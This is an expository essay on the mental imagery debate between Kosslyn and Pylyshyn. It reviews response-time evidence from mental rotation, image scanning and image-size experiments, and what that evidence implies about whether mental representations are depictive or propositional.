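# The mental imagery debate and whether behavior can reveal the format of a mental representation

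## What the two sides disagreed about

The mental imagery debate, which began in the early 1970s, is a dispute in psychology and philosophy about the representations people use when they picture something that is not in front of them. For example, most people who try to count the windows in their home from memory say that they go through the rooms in the mind's eye and count what they "see". The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn (1983) mentions a version of this task in *This Week's Citation Classic*, along with describing the shape of a beagle's ears and deciding whether a mouse is larger than a hamster. Kosslyn and his allies held that people answer such questions by inspecting an internal representation that works like a picture. Their opponents, the most persistent of whom was the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, held that the representation is a kind of description, however picture-like the experience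 may be.

### Experience, representation and work

Writers on imagery have often confused three questions: whether people experience mental images, what representation underlies those experiences, and whether that representation helps them with tasks such as counting the windows in a house from memory.

Both sides accepted that people experience mental imagery. The psychologist John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, reviewed both sides' arguments and found no one who seemed to deny it. Pylyshyn, in *Seeing and Visualizing*, objects to critics who took him to say that images do not exist. The confusion comes partly from the terminology, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes three uses: the experience, a picture-like representation that supposedly causes it, and whatever representation causes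 it, picture-like or not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added to the confusion by describing the debate as a war between believers and skeptics. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* points out, the dispute was about pictorial representation, not the existence of images.

The same article uses an analogy to explain the gap between an experience and what lies behind it. Suppose you find a box with a crude black-and-white image of a rabbit on its surface. However closely you look at the image, you can't tell how the box produces it. There may be a slide projector inside, in which case a picture produces the image, or a computer that turns pixels black or gray according to strings of 0s and 1s, in which case no picture is involved until the last step.

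A further question is whether people use the representation. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) illustrated the worry that they don't with the lights that flash on the outside of a computer while it adds. The lights change with the computation but play no part in it. If mental images are like those lights, a theory of how people count windows from memory can leave them out. Kosslyn's side therefore had to show both that the representation is picture-like and that people use it.

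### A ball on a box, written two ways

A representation's content is what it is about, and its format is how it encodes that content. Pylyshyn distinguishes both from the physical material that realizes the representation, such as brain tissue. He warns against assuming that a property at one of these levels also holds at another. For example, an image of something big need not itself be big.

In *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images* (1978), Kosslyn represented the same content, a ball on a box, in two formats: the formula ON (BOX, BALL) and a drawing. The formula is a propositional representation, which Kosslyn said must have four things: a relation or function (here ON), at least one argument (here BOX and BALL), rules of formation, and a truth value. The rules exclude fragments like "on box", and the formula is true or false depending on where the ball is.

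The drawing has none of the four. No mark in it stands for "on"; the relation appears once both objects are drawn and disappears if either is erased. The box is not a discrete argument either, since it divides into faces and edges. No grammar separates well-formed drawings from bad ones, and artists like Escher regularly draw impossible objects. The drawing also has no truth value by itself, because something outside it has to supply the interpretation. Kosslyn borrowed an example from Wittgenstein, in which a picture of a man walking up a hill could equally well show him sliding down it backwards.

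A proposition is more abstract than any sentence that expresses it, and most propositional systems give an active sentence and its passive equivalent the same representation. Anderson calls it fundamentally wrong to equate "propositional" with "verbal". Pylyshyn came to regret the term "propositional" because, as he wrote in *Representation of Knowledge* (1975), it kept its connotations of sentences despite all his efforts. He preferred "structured descriptions". In *What has language to do with perception* (1978), he used the name "mentalese" for the symbolic medium in which, on his view, all thought takes place, whichever sense the information came from.

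The parts of a depictive representation stand for parts of the object. Kosslyn and colleagues explain that the rear portion of an image of a car represents the rear of the car, whereas the "my" in the phrase "my car" represents no part of the car. Kirby and Kosslyn (1990), in *Thinking Visually*, also require that the relative distances among the parts of the representation correspond to those among the parts of the object. A drawing of a ball on a box therefore specifies the ball's size relative to the box and how near the edge it sits. The proposition ON (BOX, BALL) specifies neither, though a theorist could add propositions that do.

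Kirby and Kosslyn think that this difference has practical consequences. A person asked for the shape of the enclosed space in a capital A can form an image of the letter and find a triangle in it. A list of propositions about the letter would contain the triangle only if someone had stored it. But that comparison depends on which operations are available, since a program could work out the triangle from propositions about the three lines. Anderson, crediting Pylyshyn with the point, argued that a theory of representation makes no predictions until it specifies the processes that operate on the representation, so experiments can only test the two together. He concluded that no behavioral experiment could identify the format.

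Pylyshyn's later arguments depend on the idea of functional architecture, the set of mechanisms in a mind that stay fixed when the person learns something, draws an inference or changes a goal. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, illustrates it with a box of unknown construction that emits short and long pulses. Observers notice that a pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, except after two long-short pairs in a row. They would not find a circuit responsible for this pattern, because the pulses are Morse code for English words and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent another language, it would behave differently with no change to its wiring. An inner medium for pictures, if people have one, would be part of the functional architecture, as the wiring is in the box. Regularities in how people behave when they imagine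 things do not by themselves show that the architecture produces them.

### Why the evidence became response times

Psychologists had reasons not to rely on the obvious evidence about the format of mental images, which is what people report about their own. J. B. Watson, the founder of behaviorism, questioned whether imagery existed, since the only evidence for it was subjective, and his movement's influence kept imagery a marginal topic until about the end of the 1960s. When interest returned, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychologists treated images roughly as physicists treat electrons, as unobservable things we have reason to believe in because they explain what we can observe.

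Introspection remained a poor guide to format even after behaviorism declined. Anderson accepted introspective reports as data to be explained, but he objected to what he thought was a widespread fallacy, that the best explanation of data with some property is a representation with the same property. A computer program could print reports of picture-like experiences while working from a propositional database. He also found, in an informal count, that people who doubted imagery theory tended to report little or no picture-like imagery themselves, which is another reason not to settle the question by introspection.

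Pylyshyn goes further in *Mental Imagery*, an entry for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, where he describes the experience of imagery as one of seeing a possible world. Someone counting imagined windows attends to the windows and learns nothing about the brain mechanisms that make the experience possible. Even ordinary sight misleads people about what they have stored. They seem to see a detailed panorama, yet they often miss a large change in the middle of a scene when experimenters alternate two versions of it.

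Response times could provide evidence about both the format of an image and whether people use it, which introspection could not. Kosslyn's *On Retrieving Information from Visual Images* describes a typical procedure from 1975. A participant forms an image of a lion, hears the word "feet" some seconds later, and looks for the feet on the image. The participant presses one button if they are there and another if the animal has no such part, and the experimenter records the response time. If the image has spatial extent and the participant uses it, spatial properties such as the part's size or distance should affect the response time. There would be no reason to expect this if the participant used a plain list of the lion's properties. The method still depended on the participant's cooperation. Kosslyn's instructions asked participants to search the image rather than find the quickest correct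 answer by any means, and only the participants could know whether they had done so.

### Pylyshyn's attack

Pylyshyn opened the dispute in 1973 with *What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain*. Descriptions were the easiest thing to program into a computer, and many researchers assumed that minds also store information as descriptions. Kosslyn recalled that the paper was "music to the ears" of such psychologists. Pylyshyn complained that the vocabulary of imagery comes from pictures. People talk of scanning images, of their clarity, and of noticing new patterns in them, which suggests that memory delivers a raw pattern that the person must then perceive.

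As Anderson reports the argument, mental images behave as though they had already been interpreted, so memory does not seem to work like a collection of photographs. The words "my living room" bring the right image to mind at once, whereas someone would have to search a stack of unlabeled photographs. Tearing a corner off a photograph might remove half a lamp and part of a chair, but people who forget part of a scene tend to forget the whole lamp. They may also remember which objects were in a room but not where they stood, whereas a blurred photograph would more likely preserve the positions and make the objects hard to identify.

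These observations count only against mental pictures that are single, unlabeled snapshots. Anderson showed this by inventing a deliberately crude picture theory that accommodates them. It stores a chess position as several overlapping arrays of dots, each covering a meaningful group of pieces, with arrows between them and strings of words attached, such as "knight attacks king". The labels allow retrieval by meaning. Forgetting can remove a whole group, and the system may keep two groups without recording their relative positions. However, the words and links now do much of the interpreting. Kosslyn and colleagues accepted this. They noted that an image of John sitting could represent John, his head or his bent knees, and that the "stage directions" specifying which cannot be further images. They concluded that images cannot be the only form of representation in memory, a conclusion that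 still allows them to be one form.

Pylyshyn also argued that people must have a mental format that is neither pictures nor words. They can describe what they imagine and imagine what they hear described, and he thought only a common code could connect the two. Anderson pointed out that this leads to a regress, because if translating between two codes always requires a third, translating into the third requires a fourth. Pylyshyn replied in 1978 that the mind must analyze both a description and a percept into parts before it can match them, and that the simplest account uses the same code for both analyses. This is a fair argument from simplicity, but it is weaker than the 1973 paper's argument that a common code was unavoidable.

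The oldest objection is that a picture needs a viewer. Pylyshyn wrote that most psychological theories of representation contain a small person watching a screen and working the controls. Dennett made a version of this objection in 1969, using the example of a fool who mounts a television camera on his car and wires it to a receiver under the hood so that the engine can see where it is going. An inner picture is equally useless unless something looks at it. If that inner looking is like ordinary seeing, it also needs explaining, perhaps by a second picture and a second viewer.

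Kosslyn answered the regress objection by replacing the inner viewer with simple procedures. The "mind's eye" in his theory is a set of procedures that detect lines, angles and closed areas, and then test for categories like "pointed" or "leg". A computer can run such procedures on a stored array with nobody inside watching, so the regress stops. This seems to answer the charge that inner pictures are incoherent. Pylyshyn had a different reply, that anything visual procedures could operate on would have to be pictorial in a way that conflicts with the facts of human memory. That is an empirical claim, and the regress argument does not support it.

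### Kosslyn and Pomerantz's reply

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz published the general defense in *Cognitive Psychology* in 1977. They began by agreeing with Pylyshyn that the idea of a literal picture in the head is untenable, but they called it a straw man and wrote that "no serious student of imagery holds this view". Allan Paivio, who had proposed separate memory codes for words and images, had said much the same a year earlier. Kosslyn and Pomerantz argued that a mental image is something like the display that a computer generates on a screen. A computer can store a picture as a configuration of points in an array without containing a physical picture.

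Anderson was unimpressed by the imagery theorists' denial that mental images are pictures. He wrote that a display on a screen is a spatial array of light information, which he considered a picture. He thought the theorists had given up the word too quickly and should have specified sooner what they meant instead. The most concrete imagery theory he could find, a computer model that Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz had described in 1977, was plainly pictorial by his definition.

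Kosslyn and Pomerantz also criticized propositional theories for being so flexible that they can predict almost any finding or its opposite. They added that formats differ in what they make easy, even when the information is the same. A map makes it easy to see whether three cities lie on a straight line, while a chart of distances makes it easy to add up the length of a flight from New York to Los Angeles to Miami. Anderson answered both points by considering the processes that operate on a format. He argued that a propositional format does make definite predictions once its operations are specified. He also noted that the chart can show whether three cities are in line, if one checks whether two of the distances add up to the third, and that a string marked off in miles can measure the flight on the map.

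By then the camps were fairly distinct. The psychologists Paivio, Kosslyn, Pomerantz, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper were on the imagery side, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor also defended pictorial images. Pylyshyn, Dennett, and a group of psychologists who modeled memory with propositions, including Gordon Bower and Anderson, opposed them. When Anderson defended pictures in 1978, he was defending a theory he had opposed five years before. Pylyshyn's position was more guarded than his tone. In 2002 he called it a "null hypothesis" that thinking in images uses the same format as other thinking and differs only in subject matter, and he admitted that deep down he did not believe it. He claimed that nobody had yet correctly said what the difference was.

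Kosslyn and colleagues wrote in 1979 that neither the arguments nor the counterarguments had been definitive, and that most people had kept the position they initially found congenial. They proposed to set aside arguments from principle and find out whether experiments on imagery could lead to progress.

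## Response times in mental rotation

The best-known response-time evidence about imagery predates both the dispute and Pylyshyn's 1973 paper. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) measured how long people take to recognize that two drawings show the same object in different orientations. The time rose in a straight line with the angle between them, as if people were mentally rotating one object at a steady speed until it lined up with the other.

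### Comparing objects at different angles

The experimenters used ten unfamiliar objects, each made of ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. A computer drew each object in perspective at 20° intervals around a vertical axis. Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of drawings over eight to ten one-hour sessions, pulling a right-hand lever if the drawings showed the same shape and a left-hand lever if not.

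In half of the pairs, the shapes were the same and their orientations differed by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. Half of these "same" pairs were two copies of one drawing, one of them turned in its own plane. In the rest, the object had turned in depth about the vertical axis, so the two drawings had different outlines. The "different" pairs all showed mirror images, which no rotation can align. Mirror images have the same cubes and bends, so participants could not answer by spotting a part that only one of the objects had.

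Participants made errors on only 3.2% of the pairs. They took about 1 second to answer "same" when the orientations matched, and Shepard and Metzler estimated from the slope of the line that the average rate of turning was roughly 60° per second. If T is the response time in seconds and θ is the angle in degrees, these figures give

T ≈ 1 + θ/60

The equation predicts a time of 1 + 120/60 = 3 seconds for two objects 120° apart and 4 seconds for objects 180° apart. It is a rough summary, since individuals actually took 4 to 6 seconds at 180°. Someone who needed 6 seconds was turning the object at only about 36° per second. Individuals varied more in the slope of the line than in its straightness. When the experimenters analyzed each person and each kind of rotation separately, all 16 sets of times had a strong linear trend and none had a significant bend.

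Participants were no slower when the object had turned in depth than when it had turned in the plane of the picture. A process that operated on the lines of the drawings should have taken longer for turns in depth, because these change many of the lines and angles, while a turn in the picture plane leaves them as they were. Participants said that they saw the drawings as solid objects and could imagine turning them about either axis with equal ease. Whatever they rotated must therefore have represented a three-dimensional shape, which a flat inner picture could not do without some further record of depth.

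Shepard and Metzler also tried to estimate how much of the response time was spent on mental rotation. In some blocks of trials, participants knew the axis and direction of the rotation in advance, which shortened their times by no more than 20%. Shepard and Metzler tentatively concluded that the other 80% might be the rotation itself. However, the line relating their response times to angle suggests a smaller share, with rotation taking 1.5 of the 2.5 seconds at 90°, or 60%. Participants presumably spent the rest taking in the drawings, comparing them and pulling the lever.

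### Turning a letter before it appears

Both drawings stayed in view during these trials, so the experiment could not show whether people can rotate something they are only imagining. *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus* (Cooper and Shepard, 1973) tested this with the letters G, J and R and the digits 2, 5 and 7. Eight people saw one character at a time, tilted by a multiple of 60°, and decided whether it was normal or backward. With no advance information, they took about 500 milliseconds when the character was upright and about 1,000 when it was upside down.

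In other trials, participants could prepare by seeing an upright outline of the upcoming character for two seconds, and then an arrow pointing to where its top would be. When the arrow stayed on for a full second, they needed only about 400 milliseconds to judge the character, whatever its tilt. When it stayed on for 700 milliseconds, they were slower at the largest tilts, and with only 100 milliseconds, their times rose with tilt as steeply as they did without preparation. One would expect this pattern if people had to turn an image of the character before it appeared and sometimes ran out of time.

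The prepared image also seems to have been about as useful as a drawing. In another condition, the outline already appeared at the right tilt, so people did not need to rotate it. They answered only about 20 milliseconds faster than when they had rotated the image themselves.

Response times for letters follow a curve rather than a straight line, rising slowly near upright and more steeply towards 180°. Cooper and Shepard attributed this to the fact that letters, unlike the cube figures, have a normal orientation. Hock and Tromley (1978), in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*, supported this explanation by comparing different letters. Letters that still look upright over a wide range of tilts produced the curve, while those that soon stop looking upright produced a straight line. People may not rotate a letter that already looks upright enough.

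### Catching the image partway

Response times that increase linearly with the angle of rotation are indirect evidence that a mental image passes through the angles in between. In *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, Cooper (1976) looked for these angles directly by interrupting people while they imagined a rotation.

The six participants had taken part in an earlier experiment with the same irregular polygons, from which Cooper had calculated how fast each person rotated each shape. In the new experiment, they saw a polygon for two seconds and then imagined it turning clockwise in an empty circle. While they were imagining this, a test shape appeared, and they decided whether it was the same polygon or its mirror image. On some trials, Cooper timed the test shape to appear at the angle the imagined one should have reached by then. For a person who rotated a shape at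 1.5° per millisecond, a test shape at 120° would appear after 80 milliseconds.

If the prediction was right, the test shape would match the image and the person could answer at once. Participants did answer quickly when the shape appeared at the predicted angle, and their average times varied by only 32 milliseconds across the 12 orientations. When it appeared at another angle, they took 1.59 milliseconds longer for every degree of mismatch, or about 190 milliseconds longer for a mismatch of 120°.

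Cooper could also rule out two explanations that don't involve rotation. Participants had previously seen the polygons at only six orientations, 60° apart, but were just as fast when the test shape appeared halfway between two of these, so they were not jumping from one familiar view to the next. They were slower when the test shape appeared at an unpredicted angle, which should not have happened if they were relying on learned features that distinguish a polygon from its mirror image at any angle.

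The experiment doesn't show that the rotation is continuous because, as Cooper pointed out, an image that moved in steps of up to 30° would have given the same results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery* also notes that some of her work depended on telling people to form images and rotate them. The probe experiment shows that people can do this when asked, but it is weaker evidence that they do it unprompted, although Shepard and Metzler's participants had thought of rotating the objects on their own.

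### Does the whole object turn?

The rate of rotation varied widely between these experiments, from about 60° per second for the cube figures to an average of about 360° for the letters and about 630° for Cooper's polygons. These differences do not refute the idea of an inner rotation, since a real object can turn at any speed, but a theory of inner rotation should explain what determines the speed.

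Extra detail in an image should slow people down if they rotate it a piece at a time, but not if they rotate it as a single rigid thing. Xu and Franconeri (2015), in *Capacity for Visual Features in Mental Rotation*, cite some experiments suggesting that people can turn a detailed image of a complex object as a whole, and others suggesting that they can handle only a few parts at once.

Practice also affects response times, though perhaps not the time taken by the rotation itself. In *Mental rotation and the frame of reference in blind and sighted individuals*, Carpenter and Eisenberg (1978) gave a version of the letter task to 12 less practiced students, who took about 300 milliseconds longer than Cooper and Shepard's participants to judge an upright letter. Yet turning the letter upside down added only 350 milliseconds to their times, compared with about 500 in the original experiment.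 The comparison is loose, because the students answered aloud instead of pressing a button.

The most direct evidence that people mentally rotate figures part by part comes from eye movements. *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology* (Just and Carpenter, 1976) divided each trial with the cube figures into three stages. People first looked for a segment in one drawing that seemed to correspond to a segment in the other. They then looked back and forth between the two segments, and finally checked whether the rest of the figure would match after the same rotation. In the middle stage, people switched between the segments one more time, and took about 800 milliseconds longer, for every additional 50° of rotation.

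That works out at about 62° per second, almost exactly the rate Shepard and Metzler had found. But Just and Carpenter thought that people rotate a segment in jumps of 50° and compare it with its counterpart after each jump. If the size of the jumps varies a little from trial to trial, the average times will still form a straight line. The original participants had described something similar. On "different" pairs, they said, they lined up one end of each object and then found that the free ends did not match.

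The eye movements show that people keep consulting the drawings and that they attend to parts. They do not prove that the rotation itself is jerky, since a person who turned a segment smoothly and glanced across every 800 milliseconds would produce the same record. Eye movements may also take up some of the response time. Irwin and Brockmole, in *Mental rotation is suppressed during saccadic eye movements*, had people judge tilted characters while moving their eyes and found that rotation stops while the eyes are moving.

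People may not use the same method for all angles. *Cognitive Strategies in the Mental Rotation Task Revealed by Eye Tracking*, a conference abstract, reports that in a large sample of students, response times rose between 20° and 60° but were level from 120° to 160°. The number of glances between the objects leveled off in the same way. The researchers concluded that students rotated an image when the angle was small and compared the objects part by part when it was large. In the 1971 result, by contrast, response times rose in a straight line up to 180°. Practice may partly explain the difference, because Shepard and Metzler tested eight people for eight hours or more, which gave the participants time to settle on one method and become good at it.

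### Rotation by touch

Marmor and Zaback (1976) tested whether people who have never seen can rotate mental images, which might seem impossible if those images are inner pictures. They asked participants to compare two plastic shapes by touch. Participants who had been blind from birth took longer as the angle between the shapes increased, just as sighted people do. Carpenter and Eisenberg report that this group rotated the shapes more slowly than people who had lost their sight at around 15, who in turn were slower than blindfolded sighted people. The group blind from birth was also less accurate, scoring 91% against 96% for those who became blind later, according to *Spatial Representation and Haptic Mental Rotation* (Garbis, 1997).

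Carpenter and Eisenberg repeated the test with raised letters, a P and an F, fixed to a board so that nobody could turn them by hand. Their participants were 12 students at a school for the blind. All had been blind from birth, and five had never had any visual experience. The instructions did not mention rotation. The students took 690 milliseconds longer to respond to an upside-down letter than to an upright one, and those who had never seen anything produced nearly the same results as those who had once had a little sight. Their times also rose in a straight line, without the bend found in sighted people's times. This fits the explanation of the bend given above, because someone who has rarely come across tilted letters has no reason to treat a slight tilt as upright.

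Later results are more mixed. Garbis gave eight blind adults solid wooden blocks modeled on the cube figures. They were right only 79% of the time, and among their correct answers, the increase in response time with angle was not statistically significant. In *Mental Rotation of Digitally-Rendered Haptic Objects by the Visually-Impaired*, blind and visually impaired participants felt letters on a digital touch display. They did worse at larger angles with normal letters but not with mirror-image ones.

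Blindness itself probably doesn't make people worse at this, though. In *Mental Rotation of Figures Explored by Touch* (Szubielska and Zabielska-Mendyk, 2018), 11 people blind from birth recognized figures turned by 90° about as accurately as 11 blindfolded sighted people, and much faster. They averaged 10 to 24 seconds, depending on the figure and its background, while the sighted group averaged 32 to 55. The blind participants all read Braille and had used tactile drawings before. The experiment included only one angle, so it cannot show whether their times would have increased linearly with the angle.

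Carpenter and Eisenberg concluded that rotation requires a spatial representation but not a visual one. By a spatial representation they meant a record of where an object's parts are relative to some set of coordinates. A visual representation would add properties like color and brightness. Their result counts against the view that rotation always takes place in a visual medium, although sighted people could still use one. The result does not count against depictive representation, which can preserve distances learned by touch as well as by sight.

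### What the straight line says about format

The linear increase in response time with angle is good evidence that mental rotation is gradual. In Shepard and Metzler's equation, the time needed to turn an object by 120° is the time for the first 60° plus the time for the next 60°, as expected if the process passes through the intermediate orientation. Cooper's experiment found that people were ready for a shape at that orientation at about the time the rotation should have reached it. The order of the states is clear, though the size of the steps remains uncertain.

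Some propositional theories cannot explain why people take longer at larger angles. If the mind stores a letter as a list of the features at its top, bottom, left and right, it would only need to exchange the labels to turn the letter upside down. Garbis argues that every such turn should then take the same time. In other theories, people would not need to rotate the shape at all. *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition* (Tarr and Pinker, 1989) discusses David Marr and Keith Nishihara's proposal that people store a shape as a description relative to the object's own axes, which would be identical however the object was turned. Such a description could not by itself explain the longer times.

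A description can also include an angle, and a process can change that angle a few degrees at a time, as Anderson showed in 1978 with a propositional model of letter rotation. Picture theories also have to assume gradual change, so the assumption is no more ad hoc in a propositional theory. A graphics program, for example, can calculate where each point of a figure will be after a 120° turn and draw the figure there without drawing it anywhere in between. In either format, the gradual turning has to come from the process that operates on the representation.

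Cooper called mental rotation "analog" only in the sense that each state in the process corresponds to an orientation of the real object, one at which the person is then especially ready to see it. She said explicitly that the internal representation need not share the object's structure.

It is still unclear why people go through the intermediate states. Pylyshyn remarks that one can easily imagine a baseball getting from one place to another without passing through the points between, so people seem able to skip intermediate states in imagination. But Shepard and Metzler asked for answers as fast as possible, and their participants still took several seconds over the largest angles and said they could not turn the objects any faster. They may have been unable to skip the intermediate orientations. To imagine an unfamiliar object at its final orientation, a person has to know how it would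 look there, and the delay may come from working that out.

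## Response times in scanning and zooming mental images

Rotation experiments test how people change a mental image, but they do not show whether the image has spatial extent, with some parts farther apart than others. If it does, shifting attention between distant parts should take longer than shifting it between close ones. Kosslyn began testing this in 1973 by asking people to scan their images.

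### Distance or number of parts

Participants in the 1973 study memorized drawings, such as one of a speedboat. They later pictured each drawing, focused on one end of it, and checked whether it had some feature. They took longer when the feature was farther from that end. When they started at the motor at the back of the boat, for example, they took longer to check for the anchor than for the closer porthole.

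This experiment was flawed because longer scans also passed more parts of the boat. Someone scanning from the motor to the porthole passes the rear deck and part of the cabin, and someone who goes on to the anchor also passes the front deck and the bow. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) described how a propositional theory could use this to explain the response times. If memory holds the boat as a network of propositions, and focusing on the motor activates its entry, the activation has to cross more links to reach the anchor than the porthole. Reaching the anchor would then take longer even if the links had no length. A second group in the 1973 study recalled verbal descriptions instead of images. They found the task much harder, but distance affected their times too.

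Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, varied scanning distance independently of the number of letters scanned over. Twelve students studied rows of three letters on a line about 20 centimeters long, then covered each row and pictured it. A recorded voice told them to focus on the left or right end of the image, and three seconds later it named one of the letters. They scanned to that letter and pressed a button to show whether it was upper or lower case. The letter was about 5, 10 or 15 centimeters from the starting end, with zero, one or two other letters in between, and each distance occurred equally often with each number of intervening letters.

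Response times rose with the distance scanned and, independently, with the number of letters passed. On the depictive account, people scan across the image and take a little extra time to inspect each letter they pass. A plain ordered list explains only the effect of the letters, because a target with no letters before it is first on the list whether it is 5 or 15 centimeters from the end.

Two of the twelve students had noticed during the task that longer distances took them longer. None admitted to adjusting their answers, but the experimenters wanted a task that would make this harder.

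### The island map

Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser drew a map of a fictional island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. These seven locations made 21 pairs, and the distances between paired locations all differed from one another by at least half a centimeter.

Eleven students first learned the map. They traced the locations, studied the map, and closed their eyes to compare their image with the original. Then they drew the locations from memory, checked the drawing, and tried again until every location was within 0.64 centimeters of its true position, which took two to five drawings.

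In the test, participants heard the name of one object, pictured the whole map and focused on that object. A few seconds later they heard a second word. If it named something on the map, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line, as fast as they could while keeping it visible, and pressed a button when it arrived. If it named something not on the map, such as a bench, they pressed another button.

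The average time for each pair increased linearly with the distance between the two objects on the map (correlation 0.97). Distance therefore accounted for about 94% of the variation among the 21 averages (0.97² ≈ 0.94). Some participants said they had to slow down over the shortest distances, because four of the objects were crowded together at the lower left, but their times showed no sign of this.

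The centimeters refer to distances on the paper map. Kosslyn and colleagues claimed that a mental image represents distance in the same way as the representation people have when they look at a drawing, not that anything in the head is 10 centimeters long.

A network of propositions could also produce the linear relation between distance and response time. Kosslyn had already considered in 1975 that a theorist might insert "dummy nodes" between the locations, which represent no object and only mark off distance. A network does not otherwise need these nodes, whereas a depictive representation has to preserve distances in some form. But a depictive representation does not predict the times by itself, because a computer can read any cell of a stored array directly, without passing through the cells in between. The imagery theorist must also assume that attention crosses the image at a roughly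 steady speed.

### Answering without scanning

Eleven other students learned the same map and focused on the first object in the same way. They then only had to decide, as fast as possible, whether the second object was on the map, and the instructions didn't mention scanning. They answered more quickly than the first group, and their times had almost no correlation with distance (r = 0.09).

Kosslyn and colleagues took this as evidence against dummy nodes. If activation has to spread from the hut through a chain of such nodes to reach the well, the delay should appear whether or not people scan an image. This argument works against a network that people can't avoid crossing, but not against one they cross only when asked to scan, while answering simpler questions from a list of the seven names. Imagery theorists also need something like that list to explain how the control group answered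 without scanning.

The control group also shows that people can have an image in mind without using it. They had pictured the map and were focusing on a point on it, yet its distances made no difference to their answers. The image may have played no part in how they did this task. Kosslyn and colleagues explained a 1975 experiment by G. Lea the same way. Lea had people memorize a circle of objects and name, for example, the third one along from a given object. Response times depended on the number of objects passed and not on distance, but Lea had never required people to find the answer on the image. The need for explicit instructions, however, leaves scanning experiments open to Pylyshyn's objection that participants simulate the time a real scan would take.

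Another group of eleven students is relevant to that charge. They zoomed in on the first object until the rest of the island no longer fit in the image. They had to "see" the second object before answering, but the instructions did not mention scanning or a speck. Their response times still rose with distance (a correlation of 0.89), though they may have inferred from the instructions that they were supposed to travel to the object.

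This result is hard to explain with a simple picture theory for two reasons. Zooming in should have stretched the distances, yet the group that zoomed in was not significantly slower than the one that imagined the speck (1.69 seconds on average, against 1.43). The experimenters suggested that imagining the speck had slowed the earlier group down, or that people scan faster across larger images. Also, the second object was outside the image when the scan began, so its position must have been recorded somewhere else. Kosslyn and colleagues preferred to think of scanning as sliding the image under a fixed point of focus and adding new material at the edge, as in a computer model by Kosslyn and Shwartz. This would explain why many people say they can scan all the way around an imagined room without reaching an edge.

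### Faces at three sizes

To compare image sizes in the same people, the experimenters used simple drawings of faces with the eyes at one of three distances above the mouth. Sixteen students studied a face, covered it, and only then heard whether to picture it at full size (as large as would fit), at half that size, or so large that only the mouth was visible. They focused on the mouth in their image and then glanced up to check whether the eyes were light or dark.

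The students took longer to respond when the eyes were farther from the mouth and when the image was larger. They had memorized the face before they were told how large to picture it. This order helps to exclude another propositional explanation, that people memorize neighboring parts as one unit and so retrieve them together quickly.

The exact times fit less well. When the answer was "true", every additional 2.54 centimeters between eyes and mouth on the drawing added 109 milliseconds at half size. An image twice as long should have doubled this to 218 milliseconds, but the times at full size clearly differed from that. They also did not fit the prediction that assumed people had doubled the area. An average of the two predictions did fit, and the experimenters suggested that people had compromised between length and area. Because they arrived at this explanation after seeing the times,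 the experiment supports the claim that larger images take longer to scan more strongly than the claim that scanning time is proportional to distance.

Later experiments compared scanning mental images with scanning things people could see. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that scanning times increased with distance at comparable rates for both, although people scanned more slowly when they had to create the image from long-term memory. They concluded that images and percepts are represented similarly. Propositional theorists could accept that conclusion because, as Anderson noted, they thought that perception also produces propositions.

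### Rabbits beside elephants and flies

Kosslyn also varied the size of images in tasks that did not involve scanning. In one experiment he described in 1975, people pictured a rabbit beside either an elephant or a fly, in correct proportion, and looked for the rabbit's ears in the image. They took longer to find the ears when the rabbit was beside the elephant and so filled less of the image. The result reversed when people pictured animals beside a tiny elephant or a huge fly, so elephants were not simply more distracting than flies.

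Kosslyn's explanation was that the procedures that recognize parts need a minimum amount of space to work well. The ears of a distant rabbit are hard to make out for a similar reason. Participants often said that they had to zoom in on a small image to see the part.

The simplest propositional explanation is that memory contains a list of facts about rabbits, with no spatial layout, and that people activate more of these facts when they picture a large rabbit because they know that more is visible on larger things. The fact that rabbits have ears is therefore more likely to be active before the question comes. This explanation also fits another of Kosslyn's findings, that people take longer to form a larger image. He thought that a larger area takes longer to fill in, but activating more facts should also take longer.

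The two explanations make different predictions about parts that are small but strongly associated with an animal. People associate cats more strongly with claws than with heads, and when nobody asks them to use imagery, they confirm more quickly that a cat has claws. If an image were a partly activated list of such associations, people should also confirm the claws faster when they use imagery. But Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues report that people who looked for the parts on a mental image found the head faster.

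This result is better evidence for the depictive theory than the rabbit experiment, because the simple list theory predicted the opposite. A propositional theorist could reply that people activate the largest parts first when imagining something, since they know these are the easiest to see. Pylyshyn similarly suggests that when people imagine a tiny mouse in the corner of a room, they may find its whiskers hard to "see" only because they know real ones would be. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues complained that such explanations were ad hoc and had not helped anyone predict new results. That is a good reason to prefer the depictive theory as a guide to research, but it doesn't show that the revised list theory is false.

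People also take longer to inspect a mental image when it contains more things, regardless of its size. In one experiment, they took longer to find an animal's parts when they had pictured it beside a grid of 16 squares than beside a grid of 4. Kosslyn compared the image to a screen that has to keep redrawing its points before they fade. A limit on the number of facts that can be active at once would also slow people down.

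Kosslyn also reported preliminary evidence that images take time to fade. People were slower to answer a question about an imagined animal if they had just pictured four digits at a large size. They were also slower if the digits had been bulky plywood shapes rather than thin lines of the same height. A list of the four digits would be equally long in every case, so the test is promising, but he warned that he still lacked the necessary controls.

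### How close an imagined elephant can come

If images form in a medium of limited size, there should be a largest possible image. To find it, Kosslyn had people picture a distant object and imagine walking towards it. The experimenters suggested that the object might eventually look so large that it "overflowed" the image. Participants stopped at that point and estimated how far away the object seemed, either in words or by placing a tripod at that distance from a blank wall.

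If the object's longest side is s and its distance is d, the visual angle it fills is

θ = 2 arctan(s / 2d)

If the limit on θ is fixed, an object overflows at a distance proportional to its size. With a limit of 20°, for example, an object one meter long would overflow at about 2.8 meters, and one two meters long at about 5.7 meters.

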